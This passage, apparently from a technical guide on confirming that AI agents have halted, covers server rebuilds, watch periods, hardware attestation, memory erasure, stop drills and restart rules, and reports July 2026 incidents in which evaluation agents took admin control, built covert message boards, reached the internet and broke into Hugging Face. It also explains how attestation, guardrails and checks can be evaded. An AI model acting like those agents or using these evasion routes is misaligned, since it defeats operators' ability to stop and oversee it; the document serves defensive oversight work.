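The company could instead erase the servers and reinstall them from a clean image, a saved copy of a server's software. That would remove all the jobs on those servers, including any that nobody had found. If a search takes four hours per server and a rebuild takes one, rebuilding would also save 60 hours. Rebuilding is the better choice for server 14, where nobody knows what the agents have been doing since 5 p.m.

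The image used to rebuild a server has to date from before the agents had access, or it may contain the same jobs. Before rebuilding, engineers should disable anything that would start when the server stops responding, and copy the disk for investigators. They also have to be careful about what they restore, because last night's backup of a shared folder could still contain an instruction such as one to merge records.

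Searching is better than rebuilding when a system holds data the company can't replace. The new customer database contains three days' worth of changes, some of them correct, and reinstalling it would lose them all, so engineers will have to check its stored programs and scheduled jobs one by one. Rebuilding the servers also has no effect on cloud schedules, webhooks, outside accounts or emails to staff. Companies can make rebuilding easier by running each agent on a temporary machine and deleting it afterwards, as the federal guidance described by National Law Review recommends.

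### Working out a watch period

The watch period is how long the company keeps checking after activity appears to have ended. The schedules the company has found determine its minimum length. A scheduler may list the 2 a.m. jobs as disabled, but seeing 2 a.m. pass without any of them starting is stronger evidence.

The company should therefore keep watching past the next due time of every known schedule. A weekly job may be due up to seven days after the stop, and some schedulers add a random delay, so the company has to watch for more than seven days. A monthly job could require more than 31 days. The company should also allow time for jobs that are slow to produce a visible effect, such as a report that runs for six hours before sending any email.

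Other work starts at irregular times, for example when a customer reports a change of address. Suppose a trigger of this kind remains, and that the events that set it off occur at random, independently of one another, once a week on average. The probability that none occurs in *T* weeks is

*e*^(−*T*).

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this probability has to fall to 0.05:

*T* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 weeks.

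About three weeks of silence therefore gives 95% confidence. The same rule of roughly three times the average gap works for other rates.

| Average gap between events | Watch for 95% confidence | Watch for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 days | 4.6 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 32 days |
| 30 days | 90 days | 138 days |

The 95% is the chance that a remaining trigger would have revealed itself. The chance that nothing remains also depends on how thorough the search was. If the company thought after its search that there was a one in ten chance of a remaining trigger, three quiet weeks would reduce that to

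(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. If it had hardly searched at all and put the chance at one in two, the same three weeks would leave it at nearly 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the company would notice every event. If it noticed only half, it would have to watch for about six weeks. If it relied on the sampled network record, which had a 2% chance of showing any given refund, it would have to watch for almost three years. The payment processor's log is far more useful because it should contain every refund request, including those the processor refused.

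Time counts toward the three-week watch only if the trigger could have occurred during it. If the company closes its customer website for the first two weeks, nobody can report a change of address, so the company can't use those weeks to check for leftover work that an address change would trigger. If the company finds leftover work, it should remove it, look for similar work elsewhere and restart the three weeks, because the earlier search missed something.

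No finite watch can rule out a timer set to go off after the watch ends. A job due in six months produces no more activity than no job at all until it runs. Similarly, the FMLN's first hidden arms cache was discovered about five months after its last fighters had demobilised, and only because it exploded.

Even an action that has already happened can go unnoticed for more than three weeks. The TechRadar article cites Anthropic's statement that a false tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity, as Bourgault advises, would not have gone back far enough to find it. The company should keep the logs from its outside services well beyond the watch period, and ask each service how long it normally stores them.

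To guard against a job scheduled far ahead, the company has to find the timer entry, erase the machine that holds it, or make sure the job has no access when it runs. Blocks at the payment processor and the customer database should therefore stay in place after the watch ends. If the processor still refuses the migration's account in six months, a refund job that starts then will fail, and the company can use the refusal in the processor's log to work out where to look.

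## Using hardware attestation, and what it cannot show

After the company rebuilds server 14 from a clean image with no agents in it, the server restarts at 9 p.m. and displays a message that the new image is running. That message comes from software on the server itself, so if an agent had altered the startup software, the same message could appear while something else was running. Remote attestation gives the company a statement of what the server has loaded, signed by a part of the hardware that ordinary software can't change.

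### Measuring software as it loads

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a signing key and a set of registers. Other software can ask the chip for a signature but can't read the key. It can't set a start-up register to a value of its choice either. It can only add a measurement, which is a hash: a short code calculated from a program's exact contents. The chip combines the measurement *m* with the value already in the register:

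new value = H(old value, *m*),

where H is the function that calculates the hash. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. A program that loads late can add to the register, but it can't remove an earlier entry, and these registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

The chip doesn't inspect any software, so another component has to supply the measurements. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture for remote attestation, gives the example of a machine with a start-up program in read-only memory. This program measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting that. An altered bootloader could supply a false measurement of the kernel, but its own measurement would already be in the register. Nothing measures the read-only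 program, so the company has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

### Checking server 14 after the rebuild

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The attester, here server 14, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with the values it expects, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. The company runs its verifier on a separate machine that the agents could never reach. The relying party is the customer database, which has to accept or refuse connections from server 14. The exchange goes as follows:

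1. An engineer starts the clean image on an identical spare server and gives the resulting register values to the verifier.
2. Server 14 restarts, and each program measures the next one before starting it.
3. The verifier sends server 14 a nonce, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The TPM signs the nonce and its register values. The signed answer is a quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the values.
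6. If all three are correct, the verifier sends a signed result to the database, which lets server 14 connect.

Without the nonce, the server could send a quote saved while it was running approved software. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tried these checks with an emulated TPM, a program that imitates the chip. The verifier accepted a good quote, flagged one in which a measurement standing in for the AI model had changed, and rejected an old quote sent in reply to a new nonce. The quote also covered a hash of an agent's action record, and the verifier rejected a forged record presented with a genuine quote. This shows that the procedure works, but an emulated chip can't show how well real hardware protects its key.

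A valid signature shows that a genuine chip produced the quote, but the chip could be in a different server. If the verifier accepts every chip with the manufacturer's certificate, any healthy machine of the same make could supply a valid quote in server 14's place. The company therefore needs to record each server's key in its register of machines before the incident.

The nonce also shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may sign values it recorded much earlier. Suppose the old and new images on server 14 have the same bootloader and kernel. If the server never restarted, it could run agents for two days and then sign Thursday's start-up values on Friday night with the correct nonce. A TPM quote includes a restart counter, so the company can rule this out if it has an earlier quote to compare.

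### What each signature covers

A matching bootloader and kernel don't show that the rest of the disk is clean. A nightly job is an ordinary file that the system reads after the start-up measurements have ended. The company can cover the whole image by making it read-only and having the start-up software measure all of it.

Another method measures files as the system uses them. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a Linux kernel extension that keeps a list of these measurements and uses the TPM to protect the list from tampering. If a leftover merge script ran at 2 a.m., its hash should appear on the list. But the list shows only which files the system loaded, not what they did. If it includes a general-purpose program such as Python, the company still doesn't know which commands somebody typed into it. A 2009 system called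 ReDAS also checked certain properties of running programs, but Perito and Tsudik note that an attacker could take over a machine without affecting those properties.

Processors can also attest to a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory even the host's operating system can't read or change. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine, a software version of a computer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a valid report is evidence that the environment started with approved software. The strength of that evidence depends on the implementation, how recent the reference values are, and trust in the chip's manufacturer.

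An AI workload usually needs a GPU, which produces a separate report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that obtains a signed report attesting that the attached Nvidia GPUs are genuine and have memory encryption switched on, then places it inside the Intel quote so that one signature links the two. *PAL*M* (2026) states that Nvidia's H100 chip measures its own start-up code and firmware, but does not consider attacks in which GPUs are physically swapped.

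| Method | What the signature covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up measurement | Firmware, bootloader and kernel, in the order they loaded | Files and programs that load later |
| File measurement | Each file the kernel measured since the restart | Unmeasured files, and what approved programs did |
| Protected environment on a processor | Software in the environment when it started | Instructions and data that arrive later |
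| GPU report | The GPU's identity, firmware and security mode | Which job the GPU is running |

A protected virtual machine can make a stop harder to check, because an engineer can't look inside it from the host for leftover processes, but the engineer can still shut the whole machine down. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a proposal to put several agents in one protected virtual machine and attest to them together. An operator would then have fewer virtual machines to shut down, provided the agents had started nothing elsewhere.

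Under any method, the machine's state can change immediately after it signs. If server 14 produces a quote at 9.04 p.m. and the engineer reads the result at 9.30, somebody could have started a new program in between. The company can shorten this gap by giving the server a ten-minute lease on the database and renewing it only after a new quote. A watchdog timer is stronger. Birkholz and colleagues describe one inside a TPM that restarts the machine unless the timer regularly receives fresh attestation results. If server 14 lost its network connection, the results would stop arriving and the timer would still force a restart. The server would have to restart into the approved image, though, because a restart can also set off leftover work.

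### A known state is not proof of absence

All 20 servers could pass attestation while the migration continued on a laptop, if an agent had copied its harness there before 5 p.m. The verifier sends nonces only to known machines, so a better chip or a stronger signature would not reveal the laptop.

Seals and cameras at a declared weapons store have the same limitation. If the seals are intact and the cameras recorded nobody entering, an inspector has good reason to believe the declared guns are still inside, but has learned nothing about guns stored elsewhere, such as those in the FMLN's hidden caches. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending attestation to an entire data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access. That would protect a declared building well, but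 somebody would still have to find an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that people, including suppliers' employees, could report a data centre that its owner had not declared.

Attestation can still limit what the laptop does. If the customer database and the refund service refuse every machine without a recent attestation result, the copied harness can run but can't change a record or pay a refund through them. The company can test this by trying to connect from an unapproved machine. If both services refuse the connection, the company would know that the laptop had no access to them, even if it didn't know whether the laptop existed.

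Attestation also can't show that a remote schedule has been deleted. Suppose a cloud provider's scheduler is due to send server 14 a request at 2 a.m., and the approved image includes a program that accepts such requests. The schedule is stored on the provider's machines, so server 14's measurements don't cover it. The server could pass attestation at 1:59 a.m., carry out the request at 2:00 and pass again at 2:01 with the same register values.

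Harmful instructions are the most awkward case, because they caused the original problem. The company had approved the software that merged the wrong customers' records, so its servers would have passed attestation all week. Sokolov makes the general point that even a perfect attestation of the machine doesn't show that anyone authorised a particular action. The company could include the agents' written instructions in the measured image, and a match would then show that somebody had reviewed that version of the text. It would not show that the review was any good, or cover instructions that arrived later in an email or a customer record.

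In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent and a guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's output, in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. The signature covers the guardrail and the program that applies it. It does not cover the agent, which the developer loads afterwards so that its design can stay private, or the model, which runs on an outside service.

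In simulated attacks, the checks caught all 10 altered guardrails, all 100 altered attestation documents and all 100 altered responses, so a user can be fairly sure that the guardrail ran. But the content-safety guardrail that Jin and colleagues used recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, and an agent able to run commands inside the environment might bypass it. They suggest restricting the agent to non-executable text, and warn developers not to advertise proof that the guardrail ran as proof of safety.

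### Proofs of secure erasure

The absence of leftover software on one machine is a smaller problem, and sometimes a solvable one. Perito and Tsudik proposed a method in 2010 for small devices without a security chip. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its entire writable memory, and the device sends it all back. If a hidden program occupies *b* bits, the device has no room for *b* bits of the data and has to guess them. Its chance of returning everything correctly is at most

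2^(−*b*).

For a program of only 100 bytes, or 800 bits, that is less than one in 10^240. The verifier can then install new software on a device that holds nothing else.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device return a short code calculated from the data. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because the device could calculate it as the data arrived and discard each piece after using it. They use a code that requires a key, and the key is the last part of the random data. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to store the data. On a wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and calculating the code took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function used.

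The method works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, because a program could remain in an extra chip. The erasure routine must be stored in a small read-only area, and the hardware must be unmodified. The device must also have no outside help, since another machine could store the random data for it and calculate the answer. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) weakens this last condition, requiring only that the connection to any helper be relatively slow. The verifier asks for pieces of the stored data and allows too little time for the device to fetch them from elsewhere.

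*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven memory-erasure methods on three small devices. With the fastest hash function for each, the methods took 1.3 to 31 seconds to erase 2 to 8 KB. The quickest run used a method that guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The three methods that account for the possibility of outside help guaranteed the erasure of 90% at the settings tested, and raising that to 99% would have required hundreds of timed questions instead of 71.

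AI servers have vastly more memory. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design with Nvidia's H200 GPUs. To avoid sending terabytes over the network, the machine generates the filler data from a short starting value. It might therefore cheat by recreating a missing piece when the verifier asks for it. In the tests, the processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, and the verifier allowed one millisecond for an answer:

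40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

The method makes each piece depend on so many others that recreating one takes at least 65,536 hashes, so the machine can't do it in time. samdorey estimates from tests that wiping the working memory of one compute tray in Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours with the disks included. When the team completely filled a drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB a second, it averaged only about 160 MB a second.

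The machine has to erase everything at the same time, or a program could move from one disk to another ahead of the wipe. For the same reason, the company would have to wipe all 20 servers together or disconnect them from one another first. Some memory also has to hold the wiping software, drivers and keys. The Amodo team expects to get this memory below 1 GiB. That may be small enough for a verifier looking for a large AI model, but a nightly job of a few hundred bytes could still fit there.

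Proofs of erasure are therefore a poor fit for the company, which owns its servers and can send someone to replace the disks. They make more sense when the verifier can't touch the machine or doesn't trust its owner. Even a complete wipe is undone once the machine reconnects and somebody sends it the same instructions.

### Attestation for AI systems in 2025–2026

According to Sokolov, the standards for the general architecture and an evidence format were final by July 2026, but those for the format of a verifier's results were still drafts. A company with equipment from several manufacturers may therefore have to write some of the connecting software itself.

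Researchers have also found ways to forge the evidence. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that someone in control of a server with AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips could produce valid-looking reports using software alone. Another attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server's memory. SecurityWeek reports that it works against recent Intel and AMD protected environments and undermines Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on them. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products' protections, and Intel kept that position in its security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025).

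The physical attack probably matters little to the company, because its agents can't attach equipment to a memory chip. It matters much more to an outside inspector who suspects the owner of a data centre. The software attack matters to both, so the company should check which processors it has before relying on their reports.

Genuine reports also reveal little about how a GPU is being used. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity. They tested whether a verifier could infer activity by sending a GPU puzzles and timing the answers, because other work on the chip can delay them. Another test times a calculation to tell whether data is in the GPU's own memory or somewhere slower. They describe the results as indications of use, not proof.

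Measuring the current supplied to a GPU avoids relying on what the GPU reports. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded this current for 23.4 hours to check whether the chip was running anything beyond the work its operator had declared. It cites an earlier study by Gargiulo and Kulp that used current to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, on types of model that were new to the method. The check compares the current with a reference recording, so an operator could defeat it by running hidden work while the verifier made that recording. After a stop order, the company would declare its GPUs idle, so a heavy current would be a good reason to investigate.

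Some researchers want attestation to cover what an AI system does as well as what it loads. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes proof that an agent is running particular code from proof that a particular model produced an output, which needs a separate method. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for large shared computers that attests to whether an agent's observed actions fit limits derived from its authorised job. AEGIS also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. Such a system could have caught the company's agents merging different customers' records, but only if the limits for the migration had prohibited this.

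## Rehearsing the stop, declaring it complete and allowing a restart

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI resumed a set of security evaluations, two days after finding that agents had taken control of a software service on its research network. By 8 July agents were communicating without permission again, and from 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Once its 400 agents seem to have stopped, the company in the example will similarly have to decide whether to declare the stop complete and whether the migration can continue.

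### OpenAI's restart in July 2026

The evaluations measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, but they shared a service that supplied software packages, and in May some had begun using it to leave notes for one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following dates, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
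|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. |
| 5 July | After the service failed, responders found signs that agents had administrator control of it and opened a security incident. They took it offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. |
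| 6 July | Engineers brought a rebuilt service online. |
| 7 July | The evaluations resumed. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet just after midnight and had a new message board by about 4 p.m. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19 July | An alert arrived at 12.03 p.m., and responders began stopping the runs at 5.37 p.m. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finished blocking new runs of the evaluation. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. |
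| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shut down another model version from that family, which it had since found in light use. |

The responders already knew about the message board on 27 June, but agents stayed active on the service for another week. If staff receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds.

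By 7 July OpenAI had removed a shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given the agents control. A safe restart also depended on whether agents could still communicate with each other. An internal team had noticed the message board in May, but the leaders of the July response were not aware of it or its importance, so they had little reason to test whether agents could still leave each other notes. Agents soon found a new way to leave notes on the rebuilt service.

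Internet access also needed a more thorough test. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but an agent got through about 35 hours later. A few refused requests are weak evidence that outside access is blocked when agents can try many other requests.

Rebuilding the service also left the models unchanged. The agents that set up the new board ran on a research model that had trained while the old board and its internet access existed. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on internal coding work, not on research runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

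### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents break an operator's controls by taking significant actions nobody instructed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies' title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs agencies to use that term for AI.

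According to National Law Review, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. They should preserve the model, its saved intermediate versions, the environments and the logs, including records of actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and any AI used to cross-check them should be from a different model family.

Operators should also revoke the credentials that agents reached, rebuild the compromised environments and close any hidden channels. This cleanup has to cover more than the agents that caused the damage, because other agents can use what they left behind. In the July incident, for example, agents running on a different model found key material on 19 July that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's service, and used it to regain administrator access.

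Before restarting, an operator should:

- rebuild from verified copies of the model, harness, software images and tool settings
- fix or report the flaws that the agents exploited
- test the monitors, logs, network limits, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms
- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

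The replay is useful, but it tests a route the operator already knows about. A replay of the June run might well have passed on 7 July, because the agents that returned used a different method. An operator should therefore also give testers time to look for other routes.

The practices also cover incidents during training, when a model may learn from them. If agents received a high score after breaking the rules, continuing the run could reinforce that behaviour. If the operator penalised only the violations it had detected, the model could learn to hide them. The agencies ask operators to design a recovery that avoids both outcomes.

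The practices are voluntary, so an operator that ignores them faces no penalty. National Law Review still expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar, whose company sells security products, raises fair objections to the scope of these practices. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but none of the outside victims of the 2026 incidents was doing either when agents reached its systems. They also tell a laboratory to revoke only the credentials under its own control, which leaves victims to find and cancel the rest. And if an attacker's hidden instructions cause an agent to misbehave, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and so don't count them as an incident.

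The example company is also in an awkward position because it uses agents without training them, and its agents merged the wrong records through a mistake in the task, which may not count as breaking a control. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general guidance on incidents and may add a part on malfunctions and other unintended actions.

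### Lu's independent verifier, and who should run it

Lu's design for an independent verifier relies on the fact that checking a safety condition can be easier than doing the work it applies to. For example, a verifier can check whether a merge script is still running without knowing how to match customer records.

People set the criteria. The verifier gathers existing evidence and runs further tests where needed, such as trying a revoked credential. It then records what it checked, the evidence for each result and anything it could not settle. In an emergency, Lu would have the verifier check what remains after the shutdown, so that checking never delays the stop.

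A result also applies only to the configuration that the verifier checked, so it no longer applies if the company changes the harness. OpenAI's rebuilt package service, for example, needed a new set of checks before any agent could use it.

The company could do the verification itself, ask a vendor to do it or hire an outside firm. The company's own staff have the most access. They can log in to all 20 servers, read the register and call the colleague who wrote a nightly job. But if the head of data engineering is under pressure to finish the migration, a verifier on that team has a reason to accept weak evidence. A separate team with its own manager would be more independent and have almost the same access.

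The model provider keeps its own log of the agents' requests, but it usually can't see a script on server 14 or a schedule at another cloud provider. The model provider also has a commercial interest in a finding that its product worked.

An outside firm has no stake in the migration, but it sees only what the company shows it and may want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An expert panel in California has suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

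For a customer migration, it would make sense for a separate internal team to run the checks, using the provider's logs as evidence. An outside firm could repeat some of the checks and design the drills.

### A drill for the 400 agents

A drill lets the company measure how quickly its agents stop and how much leftover work its checkers miss. It should use credentials for the payment processor's test system and a copy of the customer database filled with invented customers.

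The drill leader first plants 20 harmless delayed jobs and keeps a sealed list of them. Each job does nothing except write a unique number to a log that only the leader can read, and each expires after a week so that any job left behind does not run indefinitely. The leader spreads the jobs across schedulers, cloud services, workflow timers, webhooks and saved instructions. At least one should start when an agent stops communicating. An outside firm should choose the hiding places if possible, because the company's own engineers would tend to plant jobs where its checkers already look.

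Another AI agent could also suggest hiding places. According to The Vanguard USA, the federal practices advise using AI to attack an operator's controls only where the AI could not harm critical systems if it acted out of scope.

The leader gives the stop order while the agents are working as a team, with subagents running and messages in the queue. The compliance experiments did not test this situation. The leader can also disconnect one server from the network and alter one harness so that it reports a halt but keeps running. If the checkers count the agent in that harness as stopped, they are relying on acknowledgements.

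Each agent's halt time runs from the order until the last activity by the agent or anything it started, according to logs that the agents can't change. Say 398 agents halt after 40 seconds, one after 6 minutes and one after 52 minutes. The average is

(398 × 40 + 360 + 3,120) / 400 = 48.5 seconds.

The company should report the slowest time, 52 minutes, instead.

The checkers then search for leftover work, and the leader compares their findings with the sealed list. The leader should also count any unrelated jobs the checkers disabled, such as backups, because the checkers could catch every planted job by switching everything off.

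If the checkers find 18 of the 20 planted jobs, they have found 90%. With so few jobs, that result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, using the usual 95% range. The difference matters when the company estimates what it missed in a real stop. If the checkers found 45 real leftover jobs and their detection rate was 90%, the expected number missed would be

45 / 0.90 − 45 = 5.

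It would be about 21 at 68% and less than one at 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, the company would have to plant 29 jobs and find them all, since 0.9^29 ≈ 0.047.

The overall rate can also hide a serious gap. Suppose the checkers found all 17 jobs in schedulers and other places they knew well, but only one of three webhooks. The overall rate of 90% would not show that they were poor at finding webhooks. It also would not measure their chance of finding a job in a place nobody had thought of, because the leader would not have planted one there.

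The 90% is the share of hidden jobs that these checkers found, on a day when they may have known that some were hidden. It is not the share of agents that stopped or the probability that a real stop is complete. The company should learn why the checkers missed two jobs, correct the procedure and hide jobs in new places for the next drill.

### Writing the declaration

After a real stop, the company should put its conclusion in writing, so that anyone deciding on a restart can see what the conclusion is based on. A declaration made at 10 a.m. on Saturday, 17 hours after the order, might read as follows.

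| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | 400 registered agents, 38 more from the billing records, and all work that any of them started |
| Time | Order given at 5 p.m. on Friday. Last recorded agent activity at 5.52 p.m. Programs on server 14 may have run until engineers erased it that evening. |
| Evidence | Model provider: no requests since 5.52 p.m. Control groups: no live processes on 19 servers. Server 14: rebuilt, and passed attestation. Schedules: 2 a.m. jobs disabled, and none started. Queue: 620 messages in a holding queue that no program reads. |
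| Coverage | All 20 servers, the model provider, the message broker, the payment processor and the customer database. Not employees' laptops or the email service's own agents. |
| Effects after the order | One £180 refund, which the processor accepted at 4.59 p.m. and paid at 11 p.m. |
| Unresolved items | 20 tasks that server 14 may have completed. Three agents from the billing records whose machines nobody has found. One supplier that has not confirmed a cancellation. |
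| Watch period | 35 days, starting again if anyone finds leftover work. Blocks on the old accounts stay in place afterwards. |
| Authority to restart | The chief operating officer, on written advice from the verification team |

The company can't yet declare a stand-down because three kinds of item are unresolved. It can state that it has found no agent activity since Friday evening in the systems it checked. Under Zhu and Wang's three verdicts, the result for the whole group is unsettled, although the company has good evidence that most of the agents have stopped.

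The declaration should say how the company compiled its list. A reader who knows that the list came only from the register, for example, can check the billing records for omissions. The declaration should also date each piece of evidence separately and say who can withdraw the conclusion. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research models, but the remaining version was discovered within six days.

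### Conditions for a restart

Evidence that the old agents have stopped doesn't show that new ones would be safe. Lu requires a checked configuration before a restart, and a review of any saved state that the new run will use. For the migration, the conditions might be:

1. Engineers know why the agents merged different customers' records, and the corrected agents keep them separate in tests.
2. No unresolved item could affect the new run or start because of it.
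3. The new agents use a clean image, new accounts and new credentials.
4. Somebody has reviewed every shared file and saved instruction that they will be able to read.
5. The monitors work, and a test alert reaches a person who has authority to stop the agents.
6. The company has completed a stop drill with the new configuration.
7. The person who approves the restart has accepted the remaining risks in writing.

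New accounts are especially useful because the company may want to resume before its 35-day watch ends. The new agents' activity could hide a leftover job if they shared the old accounts, but with separate accounts the company can treat any request from an old account as a sign of leftover work.

The company could restart 4 agents, then 40, then all 400, waiting a full night at each stage so that the new nightly jobs run. Small stages will reveal many ordinary faults but may miss problems that appear only in a large group. Four agents have much less opportunity to build a message board than 400. The company should therefore monitor the final stage at least as closely as the earlier ones.

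After July, OpenAI restarted each workload separately, with restrictions on the network, prompts and environment. It did not automatically let its lower-risk security evaluations resume. This is slower than a general restart, but it prevents a successful check on one kind of work from being treated as permission to restart another.

The migration team should attend the restart meeting because it understands the work best, but it should not be able to block a finding that the stop is incomplete. Parties to a ceasefire have that kind of power when a joint commission decides by consensus, because each can block a finding against itself.

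### What laws and proposals require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that offer others an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut the system down.

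After a serious incident, the bill would let the secretary of homeland security issue an emergency order requiring a company to act. The company would have to preserve the model and its telemetry and confirm that it had carried out the order. The secretary would then have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

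Verification would cover only the actions in the order. Proof that a company had stopped inference, for example, would not cover programs that its agents had already started. The bill leaves shutdown standards voluntary and does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so the July incident might not have triggered it, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out.

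Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that companies would do only the legal minimum. He told Reason that the result could be "a sort of false baseline of safety" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). The risk is greater if companies can meet that minimum with a shutdown ability that nobody has tested.

The EU AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to halt a high-risk system. Before the system goes on sale, its provider must document the human oversight measures and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, in many cases without an outside assessor. This produces some evidence about the design but none that a particular stop reached every subagent and scheduled job.

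California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI oversight in September 2026. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

Their recommendations go further than the federal bill in requiring advance proof. Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that independent testing would cover training as well as deployment, which would include research runs like OpenAI's.

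State officials could also order an immediate shutdown, which would apply while a court reviewed the order. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed and would investigate after every order. They would need much the same evidence to decide that the danger had passed as the company needs before a restart. The recommendations have no legal force unless California's legislature adopts them, and its members can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.
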